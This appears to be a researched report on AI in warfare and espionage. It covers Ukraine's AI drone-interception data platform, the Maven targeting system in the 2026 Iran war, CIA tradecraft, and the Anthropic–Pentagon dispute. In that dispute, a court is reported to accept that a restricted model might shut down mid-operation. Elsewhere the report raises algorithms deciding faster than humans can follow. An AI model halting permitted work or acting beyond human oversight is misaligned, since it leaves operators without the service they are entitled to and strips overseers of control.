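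Ignatius also passed on figures for the growth of Ukraine's arms industry. According to NV's *Ukraine plans AI air defense to stop Russia's terror*, the fullest account of the column, Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers at the start of the full-scale war, 70 within a year and about 500 by 2026, with another 280 companies working on ground vehicles. NV says production capacity rose from $1 billion in 2022 to about $25 billion in 2025, while 19FortyFive, retelling the same column, gives $35 billion. Even the lower figure is a roughly 25-fold increase, but capacity is what factories could make if somebody paid for it, and Ukraine could not necessarily afford to order that much.

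Ignatius wrote that if the Dataroom succeeded, Ukraine could have the foundation of a nationwide autonomous air defence within six months, a timeline that was the project's own target. Some readers missed the condition. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine to close its skies with AI air defense system* (2026) began by announcing that Ukraine would deploy such a system within months, and included the "if" only further down. Defence Matters' *What Ukraine's "AI-driven air defence" is, and what it is not* criticised recent coverage for blurring the difference between a base of data and software and a fully autonomous national shield. Ignatius bears some of the blame, because he described the finished system as one that would keep Ukrainian cities safe, and readers without heating would naturally notice that more than the word "foundation".

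### What Ukraine had by July

The six months ended around 20 July 2026, and by then the data foundation existed. The Dataroom had opened in January, and in May Fedorov said that more than 100 companies were using it to train over 80 models for detecting and intercepting aerial targets. On 8 June he announced that Ukrainian drones were intercepting Shaheds autonomously. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones start autonomous Russian Shahed interceptions* reports that one developer's system had passed combat trials in the Kharkiv region and automated 95% of the process, from launching the drone to destroying the target.

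The nationwide autonomous defence did not exist. One manufacturer, SkyFall, had trained its guidance system on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions, the method Ignatius described. DroneXL (2026), citing a New York Times report, wrote in June that SkyFall had counted only dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November, among thousands of interceptions. Its pilots were still flying nearly all the interceptions themselves. SkyFall's first AI-assisted strikes also came before the Dataroom opened.

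Air defence as a whole did improve a great deal. Kossov's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026) puts the rate at 80.2% in December 2025 and 90% in March. The gain came too early to credit to the Dataroom, within ten weeks of its opening and long before Fedorov announced autonomous interceptions. The defence ministry credited new air-defence systems and improvements to proven ones. The number of interceptors flown probably mattered more than autonomy. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi's *A war of drones* (2026), an analysis for the Ukrainian data journalism site Texty, reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55% between February and March. By May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones.

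Zelensky dismissed Fedorov on 15 July, after six months as defence minister (Livingstone, 2026, *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up*). Fedorov was therefore not in office to answer for the deadline.

### Russia changed the drone

Russia had meanwhile found that jet-powered drones could evade the cheap interceptors. Harasym and colleagues count about 350 launches of these drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine shot down began to fall. They blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate this. The interceptors' difficulty is speed more than recognition, so better training data would not solve it. An infrared sensor can target a jet's hot exhaust, but the interceptor has to catch up first, and a specialist quoted by Janes said that Ukraine would need jet-powered interceptors of its own.

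Ukraine's interception rate has partly recovered. The country stopped about 55% of the 2,730 jet drones that Russia launched in September. By 6 December it was stopping at least 80% of jet drones and 95% to 100% of ordinary Shaheds, according to the new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) gives slightly lower figures for a week in late November, 77% for jet drones and 91% for other drones.

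The higher interception rate has brought Ukrainians little relief. It had risen by more than 20 points, but Russia was launching so many more jet drones that nearly as many got through. Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 in that November week, compared with about 287 a week calculated from the September figures.

Cheap autonomous interceptors do not shoot down most of the jet drones either. Fenbert reports that F-16 fighters bring down 40% of them and that Ukraine is short of air-to-air missiles for the fighters. Against these drones, Ukraine is back to the expensive exchange that Hrytseniuk wanted to escape. The interceptors also depend on outside help. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warned in October that problems with Starlink threatened Ukraine's progress against the jet drones.

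The Dataroom has kept growing. By late November it had more than 130 companies and over 1,000 interception models, according to *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*, a report in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. The defence ministry plans to merge it with Avengers Labs, a separate platform with more than five million labelled frames of combat video, on which Britain and Denmark can already train models. These numbers show that developers find the data useful, but the ministry's announcements don't include a count of the Russian drones the models have brought down.

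Ignatius was right about the value of cheap interceptors against Shaheds, the weapon he named. Drapatyi says ordinary Shaheds are "no longer a problem for us". But Ignatius also promised relief for civilians, and 2026 has been the deadliest year for them since the first year of the invasion. The United Nations found that civilian deaths in October were 95% higher than a year earlier. Ballistic missiles account for part of that, and the toll would surely be worse without the interceptors. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, allows far more time than the Dataroom's planners did. He thinks tightly integrated hardware and software could protect the front line in three to five years, which is a different task from defending cities.

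## How the Pentagon and the CIA adopt AI, and who should control it

Ukraine improvised because it was fighting for survival, while Ignatius thought the Pentagon was wasting the money and time it had. In his August 2018 column *The Chinese threat that an aircraft carrier can't stop*, he asked whether a navy that plans its ships 30 years ahead would still be launching carriers in 2048, even though they were already highly vulnerable to attack. He had just come from a meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, of which he is a member, where speakers expected China to dominate a new kind of war fought with AI, cyberweapons and robots.

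His main source was Christian Brose, then staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Brose wanted the Pentagon to buy large numbers of cheap, expendable, autonomous machines instead of a few superb crewed ones. He calculated that only 0.006 percent of a proposed $74 billion in new defence spending was meant for science and technology. That comes to about $4.4 million, a figure so low that it may contain a misplaced decimal point, though 0.6 percent would have supported his case nearly as well. Ignatius adds that major systems took 81 percent of the Pentagon's research and development budget in 2015. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because building and testing a bomber will always cost more than the science behind it.

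The Pentagon had tried to change. As defence secretary, Ashton Carter opened an office to deal directly with start-ups, and it negotiated 60 contracts. But Christopher Kirchhoff, who had helped to run it, told the meeting that the office had slowed under the first Trump administration for lack of money and bureaucratic support.

The drone war over Ukraine partly supports Brose's view of cheap weapons. Cheap interceptors did well against ordinary Shaheds, but Ukraine still relies on F-16s against many of the jet-powered ones, and an F-16 is the sort of expensive, crewed machine that Brose thought technology was overtaking. Nobody has tested the claim about carriers, because China and the United States have not fought.

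### Maven after Google

Ignatius told a more cheerful story four years later, in the second of his December 2022 columns, *A “Good” War Gave the Algorithm Its Opening, But Dangers Lurk*. It opens at a camp in northern England where British instructors were training Ukrainian recruits for trench warfare, then recounts the decade in which the American army acquired the kind of software he had seen in use in Kyiv.

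In Ignatius's account, the army's adoption of AI began in 2018, when Mark Milley, then its chief of staff, could not easily find out which of his units were ready to fight because the army kept its records in too many separate databases. Palantir and other companies connected the databases in a programme called Army Vantage. Company technicians showed Ignatius an unclassified version, which listed each unit's soldiers, skills, weapons and ammunition. He writes that questions that once took weeks to answer now took seconds.

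The army then tried the same approach in fighting units, starting with the 82nd Airborne Division. Maj. Gen. Christopher Donahue commanded the division in 2020, under Lt. Gen. Michael Kurilla, and they worked with Palantir and other companies on how to use data in battle. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Donahue's new headquarters moved to Germany and the 82nd moved to Poland, close to the border, so the officers nearest the war already knew the tools. Kurilla went on to lead Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and made the command a test bed for new technology.

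Project Maven, the Pentagon's target-finding programme, had a worse start. Google was the leading contractor until 2018, when angry protests from its engineers about writing targeting algorithms forced it to withdraw. By 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supervised Maven and ran it as a contest. Companies tuned their models to spot, for instance, a Russian T-72 tank under snowy fir trees rather than in a swamp, and the government chose a new set of models every month. Ignatius called this a revolution for a department whose weapons usually last 30 years.

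The two columns are compatible because software is easier to replace than a ship, a few determined generals can adopt it without waiting for the whole Pentagon, and no shipyard loses orders when a model is dropped. But Ignatius learned about the monthly contest from a technology executive, and he gives no figures for the winners' accuracy. The contest also tested a narrow skill, since a model that can find tanks under trees may not be able to tell a barracks from a school.

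### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. By then Maven had grown into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. It merges satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence, and proposes targets. It included Anthropic's language model Claude. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

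American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets among them.

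Central Command, which Kurilla used to lead, had used AI on a scale that no Ignatius column had described. In CFR's *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, the political scientist Steven Feldstein identifies scale as what was new about the war. Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads the command, confirmed that it was using AI and said that humans made the final decisions to strike. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Planners may have prepared many of the targets months earlier, and many officers work at once, so the average does not prove that anybody approved a strike that quickly. But it raises the question of how long the approvals took, which Cooper's assurance doesn't cover.

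One of the first day's strikes destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The New York Times, citing American officials, reported that a continuing investigation had found the United States responsible. The reported finding does not show that Maven chose the school. The Arms Control Association notes that critics blamed excessive reliance on AI for errors of this kind. They may be right, but an old map, a wrong database entry, a misread image or a hurried approval could each put a school on a target list, and only some of those would be the software's fault.

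The bombing did not win the war either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and had all but closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as designed, and that the people using them may not have been able to keep up. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with military victory. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), the military theorist John Arquilla makes an older argument, that strategic air power failed yet again, even with AI.

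On this evidence, slow adoption was not the main problem in Iran. Maven could help officers find and hit targets faster, but a president could not use it to judge whether the strikes would make Iran give in. Ignatius partly anticipated this in 2022, when he wrote that human judgement would matter more as machines became more powerful. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* now makes the same point about analysts, who must know when to question the machine's recommendations. But Ignatius was writing about Ukraine, a smaller country defending itself against an invader, and he presented the faster kill chain mainly as a strength. More accurate fire in Kherson supported a plan that already made sense.

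Ignatius's complaint about slowness still has some merit when applied to weapons rather than software, since the Pentagon had to turn to Ukraine for cheap interceptors. The Pentagon also handled AI suppliers erratically in 2026, which can do as much harm as being slow.

### Spies with nowhere to hide

Ignatius made the same complaint about the CIA in his column of 10 July 2025, which the website Station HYPO reprinted. He argued that modern technology had destroyed the two foundations of espionage, which are cover (the false identity a spy lives under) and tradecraft (the techniques that hide a spy's movements and messages). Intelligence officers call the cause ubiquitous technical surveillance, meaning the cameras, phones and data trails that follow everybody.

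Ignatius reports, citing an intelligence source, that the CIA once gave phones to a network of agents in a Middle Eastern country and told them to switch the phones on only to send messages. The local security service found the network by writing an algorithm to look for rarely used phones. Ignatius also describes how phone data exposed American soldiers. In 2016 Mike Yeagley, a data scientist, bought commercial location data from Syrian mobile phones and looked for any that had also spent time near Fort Bragg, the special forces base in North Carolina. He found a cluster of them at a disused cement plant in Syria, the secret headquarters of the American task force fighting Islamic State. Commanders assumed he had hacked the data.

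Old recordings make surveillance harder to escape. A case officer, the CIA employee who recruits and runs agents, used to be safe if nobody was following during a secret delivery. Now a camera may have filmed the officer leaving a package and the agent collecting it a week later, and software can connect the two visits long afterwards.

Aaron Brown, a former case officer, is the column's central figure. In 2018 he warned colleagues that computers would learn to recognise people by the way they walk, and one of them called the warning "threat porn". A 2025 study of FarSight, a system that combines gait, body shape and face, reported 83 percent accuracy in checking whether a figure on camera, up to 1,000 metres away, was a particular known person. This threatens an officer whom a security service already suspects, but finding an unknown spy in a city of millions is much harder.

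That year Brown founded a start-up, Lumbra, to build programs that plan and carry out tasks for themselves, known as AI agents, and use them to gather intelligence from data. He suggests the agents could find every AI researcher, read all their papers and work out which research might threaten the United States. He also imagines a "Case Officer in a Box", a language model on an offline device that could question a source in any language. Cooper Wimmer, a celebrated CIA recruiter who now works for another intelligence company, told Ignatius that nobody would trust their life to a bot. Brown agreed that recruiting a spy will probably always take a human.

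Ignatius himself concluded that "human spies in the field will become rare." He predicted that the CIA would risk face-to-face meetings only for exceptionally precious information, and he thought it would survive as a powerful agency only if it changed its whole approach. This is a harsh verdict from a writer whom critics call the agency's apologist, and he quotes harsher ones. Duyane Norman, who had tried to build a "station of the future" for the CIA, told its director in 2019 that she was running Kodak.

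Most of these sources had left the CIA, and several were selling products meant to fix the problems they described. Ignatius examined nearly a dozen start-ups and warned that some would fail. He also reported the CIA's reply that it was adapting and already used many of the same technologies to recruit spies. His best evidence, which doesn't depend on people with products to sell, is the CIA's losses in Iran and China. Between 2010 and 2012, the two countries destroyed most of the agency's networks there after discovering that it was communicating with agents through fake websites, including a football site and a page for Star Wars fans. Those losses came from a badly designed system in which one discovery could expose many agents. They are a good argument for better technology, but weak evidence that human spying is in decline.

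### Mulligan's defence of the human source

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, responded to Ignatius in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the agency's journal, Studies in Intelligence. He cites Ignatius as an example of the belief that technology threatens human intelligence as a whole, meaning the gathering of secrets from people. Mulligan concedes much of this. He quotes Ignatius's passage on the recorded delivery and adds that the situation is worse than it suggests, because AI can automatically search all that footage, which even large numbers of human watchers never could.

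Mulligan still expects intelligence from human sources to become more important. His first reason is that AI will make good technical collection cheap, so America's rivals will have it too and it will give the US less of an advantage. He compares this with betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers with statistical models beat the old experts, but once every serious gambler had such models, the odds reflected them, and the advantage returned to people who noticed something the models missed. A human source might likewise know what a leader intends, or what is stored on a computer with no outside connection.

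He also argues that human agents can help see through disinformation. If a hostile state makes ten fake phone calls for every real one, an eavesdropper who records them all cannot tell which to believe, but an agent inside the ministry may know which were real. Finally, if AI makes electronic messages untrustworthy or breaks their encryption, spies will need to communicate without electronics, as they did for millennia.

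The argument about fakes is the strongest, but Mulligan himself raises a problem with it. Agents can use language models to invent plausible intelligence, as can people who have no secrets but want money, so reports from human sources will also contain more noise.

Spies can become both rarer and more valuable, so Ignatius and Mulligan disagree less than this exchange suggests. The Cipher Brief's *Why Human Intelligence Matters More in an AI World* sets Ignatius's line about rare spies against the claim that their value will rise, but Mulligan writes that his first argument holds even if the total supply of human intelligence falls. He is concerned with how much one more secret from a human source is worth, while Ignatius is concerned with how dangerous it has become to get one. If the danger grows faster than the value, the CIA will run fewer spies, however much it wants their reports.

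Ignatius and Mulligan disagree mainly about cover. Ignatius reports that officers who pose as bankers or consultants have become easier to spot, because each needs an online history without gaps. Mulligan wants more of these officers because he thinks cover is more useful than ever to an officer who has not been identified. He argues that a security service can investigate every paper cup a known intelligence officer drops, in case it holds a memory card for an agent, but it cannot investigate everyone who drops one. Both points are persuasive, and which is stronger depends on whether the CIA can create false identities that hold up to an online search, which the public cannot check.

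Schmidt's group, the SCSP, takes a middle position. Ignatius opened its first AI Expo with a keynote interview in May 2024, and the group published *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) two months after his column. *The Digital Case Officer* proposes that AI hold hundreds of opening conversations with possible recruits at once, while human officers take over the delicate relationships and the riskiest operations. Brown ended up close to this position when Wimmer pressed the point about trust.

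### Who can say no

Ignatius raised the question of control as early as his 2018 carrier column, which praised a paper by Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary. Danzig warned that weapons run by AI would have accidents and said their designers should plan for failure. In December 2022 Ignatius asked what would happen if an entrepreneur decided to wage a private war, if authoritarian movements took over democratic countries and turned the technology on their citizens, or if algorithms came to make decisions that they couldn't explain, faster than people could follow.

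His example for the first was Elon Musk, who had briefly threatened that autumn to cut off Ukraine's satellite internet. In 2026 Musk's company cut off Russian forces, which helped Ukraine, but a company still made the decision. Ignatius thought private innovation gave the West a great advantage so long as chief executives shared the democratic values of Western governments. He asked for constant vigilance and a broader public debate, but did not propose a law or treaty, or a body to enforce one.

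In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that AI is not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself. Talks collapsed on 27 February. Within hours, Duffy notes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the bombing of Iran began with the help of Anthropic's tools.

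In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security supply-chain risk, a label that shuts it out of military contracts. He issued designations under two laws, and the courts have split on them. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with it. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation.

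Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has been moving away from Anthropic, but inconsistently. Its chief technology officer said in September that 90 percent of its classified AI work had left the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. In July the Air Force had ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to disregard the order for now. The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model,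 which its senior officials considered important for finding weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The administration's approach, which Sanger, Volz and colleagues (2026) call "shambolic" in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, is less predictable than that of the old Pentagon Ignatius criticised.

The case also brings two of his questions into conflict. People who worry that a Musk can switch off a war will want the government to have the last word over its suppliers, which is roughly how the appeals court's majority reasoned. But a supplier's power to refuse is also a protection if the government turns AI on its own citizens. Anthropic's restrictions are a private check on the state that an unelected chief executive can impose or drop. The condition that companies share their government's democratic values doesn't resolve this conflict, because the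 company and the government each claimed to be defending those values.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, give a more definite answer than vigilance. They argue that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, it should pass laws restricting what the military may do, and if it dislikes seeing the government punish a supplier, it should strengthen the legal protections around procurement. They don't think either the Pentagon or a company that wants customers can be relied on to act in the public's interest. Legislation would address both of Ignatius's worries, since a law would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. But it depends on Congress, which Duffy describes as largely absent from the dispute. Without new law, "all lawful purposes" covers everything existing law does not forbid, and any further limit has to be written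 into a contract that the Pentagon can decline to sign.
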